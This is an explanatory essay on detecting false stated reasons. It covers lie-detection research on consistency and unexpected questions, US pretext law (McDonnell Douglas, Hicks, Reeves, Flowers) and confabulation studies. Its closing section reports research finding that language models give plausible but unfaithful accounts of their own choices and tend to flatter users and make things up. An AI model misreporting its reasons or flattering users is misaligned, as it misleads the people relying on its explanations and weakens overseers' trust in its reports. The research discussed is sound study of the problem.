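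The lying pairs had agreed on their story beforehand, so their agreement was the kind that C. I. Lewis thought worthless. In *Deception among pairs* (Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson, 2003), 120 students judged such pairs, and they still most often justified their verdicts by citing how well the partners' stories matched. Students who received more statements were no more accurate than those who received fewer.

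An experiment with 10 pairs on each side can easily miss a real difference or show one by chance, but larger experiments have produced similar results. For *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent* (2016), Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues interviewed 60 people three times about their plans. The liars used a cover story to hide a criminal plan, but they repeated, omitted and added details much as the truth-tellers did.

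Hudson and colleagues tested 160 people. Truth-tellers watched a short nature documentary. Liars stole a USB stick and read a one-page summary of the documentary so that they could claim to have watched it. Everyone described the film, waited three minutes, and then described it again. Fifty-seven percent of the liars reported using a strategy for telling their story, compared with 23 percent of the truth-tellers. The two groups repeated and omitted similar numbers of details, but the truth-tellers added more new ones, so the liars were, if anything, slightly more consistent. Contradictions were again too rare to analyse.

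Hudson and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Annelies Vredeveldt, Peter van Koppen and Granhag as evidence that this pattern is general. The review found that in most studies of adults in ordinary interviews, liars were at least as consistent as truth-tellers. However, pairs of children or teenagers who invent an event together usually agree less than pairs who experienced it, perhaps because young liars don't yet see how much a matching story would help them.

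### What the pooled results show

The preprint *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* reports four new meta-analyses, which combine 257 results from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It separates four kinds of consistency, and the guest needs different evidence to check each one. He can look for contradictions within one conversation with the bouncer, between two such conversations, between the bouncer and his colleagues, or between the bouncer's story and the facts.

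The table gives each difference as *g*, the gap between the average truth-teller and the average liar, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts *g* into the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar, assuming scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cue of no use to the guest would score 50 percent.

| What the questioner compares | *g* | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
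| --- | --- | --- |
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different people | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and independent evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

For two statements by the same person, the data were nearly ten times as probable if liars and truth-tellers are equally consistent as if they differ. This is evidence that there is no difference, not just a failure to find one. The difference within single statements was fragile and came mainly from rare contradictions. The studies of groups disagreed too much to show whether liars match each other less well than truth-tellers do.

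If the guest asks ordinary questions, he should therefore assume that a lying bouncer is about as likely to answer consistently as an honest one. Ten consistent answers would leave his suspicion about where it started. He would do much better to check the bouncer's story against other evidence.

### Questions the liar has not prepared for

Liars can prepare answers only to questions they expect. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) therefore asked pairs about a lunch that some had shared and others had invented. They began with expected questions, such as what the pair did in the restaurant, then asked unexpected ones, such as who finished eating first or where the two sat in relation to the front door. Lying and truthful pairs agreed equally well on the expected questions, but the liars contradicted each other more on the unexpected ones. According to the review *Detecting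 Deception within Small Groups*, answers to the unexpected questions could be used to classify 60 to 80 percent of the liars and truth-tellers correctly.

A liar questioned alone has no partner to contradict, but he may find an unexpected question harder to answer in detail. In *Sorting the Liars from the Truth Tellers*, Lancaster and colleagues had 40 people perform five tasks in a room while 40 others watched the room through a window and made up a story about having done five tasks there. The interviewer asked questions in pairs, an expected question followed by an unexpected one that required a different perspective in space or time. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* reports that the liars in that study gave fewer visual and spatial details in response to the unexpected questions than to the expected ones.

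Another method is to change the form of the answer. In an earlier experiment, liars had been less consistent than truth-tellers when they drew a place and also described it in words. Leins, Fisher and Vrij (2012), in *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility*, tested whether the difficulty came from drawing or from switching between forms. They interviewed people twice about a room, asking some for two drawings, some for two descriptions and some for one of each. The difference in consistency between liars and truth-tellers was larger among those who switched. Their explanation is that someone who has seen the room can use the same memory in either form, while a liar has only an idea of what he is supposed to have seen.

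Hudson and colleagues tested two changes of format, and neither exposed the liars. They asked half of their participants to give the second account in reverse order, and gave about half of them a new interviewer. People left out more details when they told the story backwards, whether or not they were lying. The liars had a written summary to work from, which may have made lying easier than usual.

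It is also hard to keep the questions unexpected. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* warns that liars who hear about them may add seating plans and other obscure details to their stories in advance. Liars may also adapt to questions that strain their attention. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* predicts that they will rehearse, or gain time by asking for the question to be repeated.

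### An interview designed to break the repeat strategy

Masip and colleagues tried to remove everything that makes it easy for a liar to repeat himself. They had 24 criminology students steal a wallet, and 24 others play Tetris, do some arithmetic, look up "dinosaur" on Wikipedia and watch part of a documentary. The thieves could ask the experimenter anything they liked about those tasks, and then had to convince an interviewer that they had spent the time doing them.

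The thieves asked 215 questions, of which 197 were about the main activities and only five were about incidental details, such as the Homer Simpson poster on the office wall. The interviewer then asked 16 short questions about the activities and the room, and told everyone to answer quickly. A week later, a different interviewer asked the same questions without warning.

This time the liars were less consistent. Innocent students repeated their answer to 89 percent of the questions, and guilty students to 71 percent. A changed answer was therefore about 2.6 times as likely from a guilty student (29 percent versus 11 percent). If 20 percent of suspects were guilty, one changed answer would raise the probability of guilt to 40 percent, and one repeated answer would lower it to 17 percent.

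Truth tellers and liars differed more in consistency on questions about the main activities (93 percent against 67) than on questions about incidental details (86 against 76), which the researchers had not expected. Masip and colleagues suggest that a person who has to invent an answer on the spot may remember it well. If so, asking a liar about something he has never thought about may produce a lie he repeats consistently.

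"I don't know" also counted as consistent if a student said it both times, although guilty students gave such empty answers far more often. Consistency alone classified 69 percent of the students correctly. When the researchers stopped counting repeated empty answers as consistent, the figure rose to 94 percent, or 45 of 48 students.

The best test, which didn't involve repetition, was whether students could correctly answer questions about what was in the office. Innocent students answered 84 percent correctly and guilty students 33 percent. The two groups' scores didn't overlap, so anyone who knew what was in the office could have separated them perfectly with a suitable cutoff. The interviewers, who didn't know, were right 54 percent of the time. They recognised 71 percent of the truth-tellers but only 40 percent of the liars, because they tended to believe people.

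These rates come from 48 students, and the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same students they then classified. When they instead predicted each student's status from the other 47, the rates changed almost not at all. But they acknowledge that this check can't replace a new sample, and that cutoffs may differ between situations. The thieves' task was also unusually hard, because they had to lie about a room they had never entered.

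### Keeping the evidence back

A questioner who already has some evidence can wait to reveal it until the suspect has committed to a story. Psychologists call this the strategic use of evidence. In a 2005 experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, some participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video store, while others moved the briefcase as they looked for a film. Both groups could have left fingerprints on it. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprints first, the thief can say that he moved the briefcase while looking for a film. If the interviewer first asks whether the suspect touched the briefcase, an innocent person has little reason to deny it, but a thief may.

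Liars' and truth-tellers' statements fitted the evidence equally well when the interviewer disclosed it early, but liars contradicted it more than truth-tellers did when he disclosed it late. In a second experiment in 2006, 41 police trainees who had learned the technique judged 85 percent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for 41 trainees who had not.

The interviewer can also reveal the evidence a little at a time. He might begin with "we have information that you were in the neighbourhood" and end with "we have video of you entering the house". A liar who adjusts his story at each step makes it fit the evidence better but contradicts what he said before. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg, finds that liars' countermeasures can preserve one kind of consistency while weakening another, and recommends looking at all kinds together.

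This method has the strongest evidence in the field, but it doesn't always work as intended. In a 2012 experiment with a stolen book, disclosing the evidence gradually produced a large gap between liars and truth-tellers, mainly because the truth-tellers' accounts fitted the evidence unusually well. The liars contradicted the evidence hardly more than liars who had heard it at the start.

In the pooled results, the gap between statements and evidence was largest when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually. This supports asking the bouncer about exceptions to the shoe rule before pointing at the man inside in white trainers. But the guest can only do this if he has seen the man. If he has no facts of his own, he can still listen for details he could check later. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* combines 28 results and finds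 that truth-tellers give more checkable details than liars, by about half a standard deviation. The difference was smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible, as the bouncer does.

### From alibis to reasons

Most of these experiments used students, trivial crimes and lies the experimenter had requested. A real suspect may be more frightened or have had far more practice. Hudson and colleagues came closer to real life by letting most participants choose whether to lie, but nobody risked prison.

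A bigger difficulty for the guest is that the experiments test lies about what people did or plan to do, while he wants to know why the bouncer refused him. The student with the false alibi has never seen the office, but the lying bouncer was at the door, saw the shoes and remembers the queue. If the guest asks him to draw where everyone stood, he can do it from memory, because he is lying only about why he made his decision. Methods that expose liars by their lack of a memory should therefore work much less well on him.

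The guest could ask unexpected questions about the decision itself, such as whether the bouncer noticed the shoes before he saw the guest's face, or what he would have done had the guest offered to change them. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* gives some support for this. It describes an experiment in which truth-tellers and liars gave similar amounts of detail about what they intended to do, but the truth-tellers gave more detail about how they had planned it. The liars had prepared a false intention but no account of how they had planned it. A lying bouncer may likewise have prepared "it was your shoes" without deciding when to say he noticed them. However, if the refusal took two seconds, very little led up to it, and an honest bouncer may not remember any of it.

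### A liar who can work everything out

An unexpected question is hard for a liar partly because his answer has to fit everything else he has said. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein modeled this difficulty mathematically in "Complex Questionnaires" (2014). In their model, a questioner writes a list of questions and decides in advance which combinations of answers he will accept. Honest people answer truthfully. A liar looks for a combination that will pass, but he can detect only simple patterns in the accepted combinations.

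For example, suppose a man claims that he worked late in a corridor with a light switch at each end. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. The interviewer asks three yes-or-no questions about one evening: was the first switch up, was the second switch up, and was the light on? Of the eight possible combinations of answers, only four can be true:

- no, no, no
- yes, yes, no
- yes, no, yes
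- no, yes, yes

A liar who compares the answers two at a time will find no pattern, because any answer to one question can go with any answer to another. He can see the rule only by considering all three together. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 2 chance of giving a possible combination for one evening, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so every time if the interviewer asks about ten. The interviewer needs to know how the light works, but not how the switches stood on any of those evenings.

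Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a sufficiently complex questionnaire lets the questioner treat truthful people exactly as he wants, while leaving a dishonest person almost no chance of success. In their proof, the liar fails because the questions are too complex for him, even if he is calm and has a good memory.

Honest people would have trouble with such a questionnaire too. If the man really worked in the corridor but misremembers 5 percent of the answers at random, he has only a 23 percent chance of giving ten combinations of answers that are all possible. The interviewer would have to forgive some errors, which would also make it easier for a liar to pass.

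A liar who can consider three answers together spots the rule and passes every time, even if he has never been in the corridor. The interviewer can use rules that link more answers, but a liar who can work out every acceptable combination will choose one that suits him, and his consistency will then be worthless as evidence. A company that explains its decisions by letter may come close to having this ability, since it can use software to compare each new explanation with all its earlier ones before sending it.

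A liar can't work out a fact he has no way of knowing, however much he reasons. Masip's thieves failed to describe the office because they had never seen it, and knowing the rules of Tetris couldn't have helped them work out that there was a poster. Likewise, the bouncer can keep all his answers consistent without knowing that the guest's friend got in an hour earlier in the same white shoes.

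## How do courts decide that a stated reason is a pretext?

If the refused guest sues the club, a judge or jury must decide whether the shoes were a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one. They can't see into the bouncer's mind any better than the guest can, but the court can order the club to hand over its records, and they can hear the bouncer and his manager answer questions under oath. American courts have spent half a century working out what such evidence proves, mostly in cases about employment and jury selection.

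### Who has to prove what

In 1964 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic. Green protested that the company was racist, and joined a "stall-in" in which activists stopped their cars across the roads to its plant. When the company advertised for mechanics a year later, he applied, and it rejected him, citing his part in the protests. Green had taken part, and had pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic, but he disputed that this was why the company had rejected him.

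In the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the justices set out three steps for such cases:

1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he was qualified for an open job and applied for it, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for rejecting him.
3. The applicant gets a fair chance to prove that this reason is a pretext.

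The first step rules out the most common innocent explanations, that there was no vacancy or that the applicant couldn't do the work. At the second step, the employer only has to produce evidence that, if true, would explain its decision. This gives the applicant a specific claim to attack, but he has to persuade the court throughout. Green's best evidence would have been that white employees kept their jobs after doing something comparably serious to the company. Lawyers call such employees comparators. Statistics about the company's hiring could also help him, but the justices warned that a general pattern might not settle an individual case.

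### What a false reason proves

Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, had a satisfactory record until he got new bosses in 1984. Within months they had suspended, demoted and fired him, citing rule violations and a threat he had made to his supervisor. The trial judge didn't believe these were the real reasons. Hicks was the only supervisor they had disciplined for his subordinates' violations, they had been more lenient with colleagues who did worse, and his supervisor had provoked the threat on purpose. Hicks still lost, because the judge found he had proved a "crusade" to get rid of him but not that it was racial rather than personal.

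In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that a court that disbelieves an employer's explanation doesn't have to find discrimination, because the law punishes discrimination, not false explanations. Justice Scalia added that it would be absurd to call a company a liar whenever a court disbelieves it, because the company usually has to rely on what an employee says about his own state of mind. The dissenters objected that employees would now have to disprove innocent reasons that the employer never gave. They had a point, since Hicks lost at trial because his bosses might have acted on a grudge, which they hadn't offered as their reason.

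Seven years later the Court considered how much a false reason *can* prove. Roger Reeves was 57 and had worked for a toilet seat maker for 40 years when it fired him, supposedly for keeping bad attendance records. Most of the alleged errors concerned employees he had recorded as arriving at 7 a.m. for the 7 a.m. shift. The company said they must have been late because they couldn't have reached their workstations by then. Reeves and another supervisor explained that the time clock often failed to read people's cards. When that happened, they checked who was at work and wrote in "7 a.m." The director of manufacturing, who had recommended firing Reeves, admitted that the clock sometimes failed. According to Reeves, this director had told him he was so old that he "must have come over on the Mayflower".

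In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the first-step evidence, together with proof that the employer's reason is false, can be enough for a jury to find discrimination. A jury may treat dishonesty about something important as a sign of guilt. The employer is also in the best position to give the real reason, so if the one it gives is false, discrimination may be the most likely explanation left. But the employer still wins if the record conclusively shows some other, nondiscriminatory reason, or if the proof of falsity is weak and there is plenty of independent evidence that it didn't discriminate.

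A jury may infer discrimination from an employer's false reason but doesn't have to. Some made-up numbers show why this makes sense, though no court has real ones. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 20 percent chance of discrimination, and 90 percent of employers who discriminate give a false reason. If 15 percent of other employers also give one, perhaps to hide a grudge or a blunder, a false reason raises the chance of discrimination to 60 percent. That is enough in a civil case, where the jury only has to find discrimination more likely than not. If 30 percent of other employers give one, the chance rises to only 43 percent, which is not enough.

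*Hicks* and *Reeves* still stand, but the three steps may not last. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have urged the Supreme Court to reconsider the steps, but in January 2026 it declined to hear a case that asked it to, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has refused to abandon the steps because it is bound by its own precedent. The Employer Handbook's *Two Judges Just Volunteered to Kill a 50-Year-Old Discrimination Standard* (2026) reports that two of the three judges in one appeal would welcome a case that let them abandon the steps.

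The critics mainly worry that judges use the steps to dismiss good cases before trial. In December 2025 another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, corrected a judge who had done something similar. According to The National Law Review, the judge had confused the pretext test with a separate test that lets an employee get to trial with any "convincing mosaic" of evidence. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that judges would dismiss far fewer cases before trial without the three steps. A false reason would presumably still be evidence of discrimination.

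### Reasons that change

Courts also become suspicious when an explainer changes their stated reason. Reeves testified that on the day he lost his job, the director blamed him for failing to report one employee's absence on two days. Reeves had been in hospital on both days. At trial, the company's president said she had fired him for intentionally falsifying pay records, but the company offered evidence only that the records were inaccurate.

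The stated reason changed more quickly in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005). A Texas prosecutor removed a Black man named Billy Jean Fields from a murder jury, saying that Fields wouldn't vote for a death sentence if the defendant could be rehabilitated. Fields had said no such thing. When the defence pointed this out, the prosecutor mentioned that Fields's brother had a criminal conviction. The conviction was real, but the Supreme Court treated it as an afterthought because the prosecutor brought it up only after his first reason had failed.

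### Carolyn Wright and the jurors the prosecutor kept

Lawyers in American criminal trials can remove a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason, but since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) prosecutors may not remove jurors because of race. If the defence shows grounds for suspecting that a prosecutor did, the prosecutor has to give reasons for the removal, and the judge decides whether they are the real ones.

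In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a Black man whom the same white prosecutor had tried six times for the same four murders. In the first four trials, the prosecutor tried to remove all 36 Black prospective jurors he could have removed. At the sixth, he could remove people from a group of 26, six of whom were Black, and he removed five Black people and one white person. If he had picked six people at random, the chance of removing at least five of the Black prospective jurors would have been about 1 in 1,900. Prosecutors don't choose at random, though, and in a town of 5,000, Black residents may have been more likely to know the defendant's family.

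Carolyn Wright, one of the five, strongly supported the death penalty and had a relative who worked as a prison guard, so she might have seemed a good juror for the prosecution. The prosecutor said he removed her partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as the defendant's father. The Court compared her with three white people he had accepted.

| Prospective juror | People she or he knew in the case | Known link to the defendant's family | Prosecutor's decision |
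| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carolyn Wright (Black) | 34 | Had worked at the same Wal-Mart as his father | Removed |
| Pamela Chesteen (white) | 31 | Had served several of them at her bank | Accepted |
| Bobby Lester (white) | 27 | Had met some of them at the same bank | Accepted |
| Harold Waller (white) | 18 | None mentioned | Accepted |

A rule such as "remove anyone who knows more than 31 people" would fit all four decisions. The furniture store had also sued Wright, but not Chesteen, 13 years earlier over a debt she had since paid. The two women were not an incoherent pair, because such a pair must match in every permitted feature. The Court doesn't require an identical white juror, and a defendant who needed one would hardly ever win.

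The prosecutor's questions made his explanation hard to believe. He asked 145 questions of the five Black people he removed, but only 12 questions of the 11 white jurors who served. If he had been worried about Wright's connections, he would presumably have asked Chesteen about hers, but he asked her no individual questions about them. The Court pointed out that a prosecutor can use uneven questioning to find excuses for removing Black jurors. Uneven questioning also leaves little on record about the white jurors, so the defence has little to compare.

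He also got facts wrong, saying that Wright had worked with one of the defendant's sisters and that another Black woman was the defendant's aunt. The justices accepted that prosecutors make honest mistakes in hurried hearings, but they thought a series of mistakes, all about Black jurors, suggested pretext.

The Court overturned the conviction by seven votes to two, relying on all this evidence together without deciding whether any one part would have been enough. Justice Alito agreed because the case was so unusual, and wrote that in an ordinary case he would have accepted the prosecutor's reasons. In dissent, Justice Thomas argued that any competent lawyer would have removed Wright. He may be right, but having a good reason available does not show that the prosecutor acted on it.

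### A reason that arrived late

Some decisions have no comparators because nobody makes similar ones. In 2018 US Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

The Supreme Court rejected this explanation in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, although Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) notes that the Court found the reason reasonable and reasonably explained. The evidence against it was the order of events, since the request that supposedly led to Ross's decision came after he had made it. According to the Court's account, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Department of Commerce v. New York*, Ross had wanted the question since he took office and told his staff to make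 it happen. He waited while they looked for another agency that would ask for the data, and then he contacted the attorney general himself.

The Court objected that the only stated reason seemed contrived, according to LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019). It didn't object to officials having unstated reasons as well. Four justices disagreed with this part of the ruling. One of them, Alito, wrote that courts have no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", as WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports. The majority sent the decision back without saying what the real reason was, and the government soon dropped the question. Unlike Hicks, who had to prove his employer's real motive, the people who challenged the census question won by showing that the stated reason was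 false.

### Tests that ignore the explanation

Researchers can also look for discrimination without asking anyone for a reason. In a correspondence test, they send employers fictitious applications that are matched or randomised except for one feature, often a name that suggests the applicant's race.

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published one of the largest such experiments in 2022, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They aimed to test up to 125 vacancies per company, in different places, and to send eight applications to each, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones. Companies contacted about 25 percent of the applicants with white names and 23 percent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

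Names were assigned to applications at random, so qualifications can't explain the gap. But no single pair of applications would have shown it. A recruiter who calls one applicant and not the other may have stopped reading after finding enough people, and sometimes the Black applicant gets the call. If applications are treated as independent, a researcher would need about 6,500 of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size at one company. Kline, Rose and Walters sent each company at most about a thousand in total.

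The researchers could still identify some of the companies because the gaps varied so much. The 20 percent of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers concluded that 23 companies discriminated against Black applicants, and they based none of these findings on a single refusal. Their method should keep the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent, or about one company.

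This is strong evidence about a company's habits but weak evidence about any particular rejection, because a company with a large gap still turns down many Black applicants for the reasons it gives them. The test also stops at first contact, so it misses an employer who interviews everyone and then discriminates.

### Who may see the formula

A customer rejected by an algorithm may be able to have someone examine it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025, in the case of the Austrian phone customer (C-203/22), that a company can't explain a decision just by sending a complicated formula.

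When a company claims a trade secret, the regulator or court that sees the information has to weigh the customer's rights against the company's in each case. An Austrian law normally denied customers access if it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

Whoever examines the formula still has to check that the company used it. Reproducing one customer's score wouldn't prove much, since the company could have written a harmless formula afterwards that gave her that score. Checking whether the formula reproduces the scores of several thousand past customers would be a much better test.

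### What a careful defendant can do

Comparators are often scarce. A company may have fired only one finance director in its history, and an employer can usually find some difference between any two people. Even good comparators may not be enough to establish the motive, as in Hicks's case.

A change in an employer's stated reason is also ambiguous evidence of pretext. The employer may have had several reasons from the start and mentioned the kindest one first, or may have learned more after the firing. The new reason is more suspicious if it contradicts the first, or if the employer thought of it only after the employee had disproved the first.

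A well-advised employer may not need to change its story. vLex's *Supreme Court Says Pretext Alone Is Sufficient Basis For Proving Discrimination* concluded from *Reeves* that employers should document performance problems. This is sound advice for honest employers, but a dishonest one can follow it selectively. Reeves's company studied the efficiency of his production line and put him on probation. It didn't study the line run by a supervisor in his thirties, although company records showed that the two men were almost equally productive. An employer that watches only the person it wants to fire will probably find some real faults, and everything it says about them may be true, so the court has to ask whom else the employer watched.

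## What if the explainer does not know its own reasons?

In *Hicks*, Justice Scalia had in mind a company that in good faith passes on an employee's false account. The employee may believe the account too, like the bouncer who reacts to a guest's skin colour but sincerely blames the guest's shoes. This confabulation misleads the guest as much as a lie would.

Psychologists have argued for nearly fifty years over how much people know about the causes of their own decisions.

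### Four identical pairs of stockings

The shoppers Roberto, Swati and Sylvia are imaginary, but they are based on a real experiment. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

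Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by remembering how they made it. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people has probably asked herself why people enjoy parties, then checked that no one she strongly dislikes was there. Her answer is correct if the common explanation happens to fit her case.

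If this is right, an outsider who knows the same theories should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on a job applicant. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

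For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the women's reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the women's correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did no better. The two groups gave very similar answers, whether or not those answers were right.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is not evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By this standard, a bouncer who sincerely says "it's your shoes" may only be repeating a common belief about why clubs turn people away, which the guest already knew.

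### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment can't identify which shoppers were wrong, since some of those who chose the right-most pair would have chosen it wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

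Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. The figure was at most 26 percent when it included everyone who later identified a swapped photograph. Even with unlimited time and less similar faces, people noticed no more than 27 percent on the spot. Among those who noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have spotted such a trick, and many were astonished to learn they had just missed it.

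Meanwhile they explained choices they hadn't made. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, so it can't have been a reason for the original choice. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn-looking woman.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged how certain, detailed and emotional each one was. Explanations of swapped and genuine choices scored the same on average. They were also about equally long and contained as much laughter. The one difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5 percent of those explanations, so a listener would have had almost no way to recognise a confabulation by how it sounded.

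This doesn't show that people are usually wrong about why they do things. Johansson and colleagues designed the experiment to avoid suspicion, and they have no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps if told to look for them. Someone holding a photograph may also take "why did you choose her?" as a request to say what is attractive about the face, much as Swati justified her stockings. Unlike the participants whose photographs were swapped, the bouncer has to explain a decision he really made, and he may know more about it.

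### What the shoppers could have known

In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner objected that Nisbett and Wilson's results don't hold up when checked for demand characteristics, the cues that lead participants to say what they think a researcher expects. Nisbett and Wilson had partly conceded this, acknowledging that some shoppers might have denied that position mattered because they didn't want to look silly. If so, a famous demonstration of confabulation includes some lies that the experimenters couldn't identify.

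Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, defend the shoppers' answers with an argument they credit to Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. Shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, usually from left to right. Suppose a shopper's rule was to prefer each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. With identical pairs, this rule always leads to the last one. She chose by comparing quality, so "quality" is a correct answer, and position only determined the order of her comparisons. Likewise, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one hasn't chosen it for being the Thursday flat.

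*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that sceptics look for the causes of a mental process, when introspection is only supposed to reveal the process itself. Sher and Winkielman (2014), however, reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences, and that the way minds are organised makes it likely that something can affect a person's decision without that person being able to report it.

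Even if the defence clears the shoppers, it doesn't help the guest much, because an explainer can be right about the last step of a decision without knowing what led to it. Suppose unease about dark-skinned men makes the bouncer inspect their shoes more closely, and he refuses anyone whose shoes he finds fault with. "I didn't like his shoes" is then a correct report of his last thought before the refusal. But he would have let in a light-skinned man in the same shoes, and that is what the guest wants to know.

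### When people do know

Newell and Shanks also point to later studies in which people explained their own choices better than outsiders could. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these statements with weights estimated from the choices. To find out whether participants were merely inferring their weights, the researchers showed other people all 100 choices and paid them to work out the weights.

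| What people chose between | Average correlation, deciders' own reports | Average correlation, paid observers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homes | 0.80 | about 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 |

In a second experiment with homes, deciders averaged 0.86. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, they predicted 0.44 on average. By Nisbett and Wilson's own test, the deciders knew something about themselves that an outsider couldn't infer.

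The participants had some help, though, because the attributes were on the screen, the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose, and caring about kitchens is not embarrassing to admit. They were also worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had looked at only one. Between 35 and 47 percent described their method fully correctly, compared with 17 percent expected by chance.

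Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Factors such as the method a person had used to choose and how well they understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. None of the personal traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including how well people thought they understood themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A listener therefore can't learn much by asking someone whether they are sure of their reasons.

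A bouncer who judges shoes and jackets all night can probably report fairly well how much they matter to him. I expect he would be much less reliable about a reaction to a face if it took half a second and he would hate to find it in himself. The observers heard no explanations and still learned a good deal about what mattered from the decisions, which is encouraging for the guest.

### Does a language model have anything to report?

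*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (July 2026), argues that language models' explanations of their own answers are "highly plausible, questionably faithful". Its main argument, which comes from the researcher Sarkar, is that a model explains an answer the same way it produced it, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and has no information about how the earlier prediction worked. The paper adds that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models tend to agree with users and to make things up.

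If they are right, a chatbot asked for its reasons is always in Roberto's position. It can't knowingly misreport a process it can't observe.

However, the argument from a shared process seems hasty. While a model writes its explanation, it can still draw on the intermediate results it computed when it read the question and wrote the answer, so some information about the decision is available. Only experiments can show whether the explanation uses it. Herrewijnen and colleagues say only that genuine introspection is unlikely.

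*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared what models chose with the reasons they gave. The researchers had four small or mid-sized models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a formula to earlier choices, with a weight for each attribute. The formula correctly predicted 80 percent of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the one the formula identified only 61 percent of the time.

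The 25 percent expected from guessing among four attributes is too low a benchmark, because a model that named any attribute on which its chosen option was better would often be right by luck. But the formula is only an estimate, so some mismatches may come from errors in the formula. The scores varied from 37 percent for one model choosing software to 85 percent for another choosing policies. There was no obvious motive for deception, so the models' errors look more like Roberto's than like a lying bouncer's.

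**Predicting oneself.** In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues gave language models a version of the outsider test. They trained a model on facts about its own behaviour, then asked it to predict how it would respond in new hypothetical cases. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. They concluded that the first model had privileged access to some facts about itself.

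Other researchers think similarity explains the result. Models predict each other better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey accepts that models have some privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but denies that these results show any explicit awareness of how they process information.

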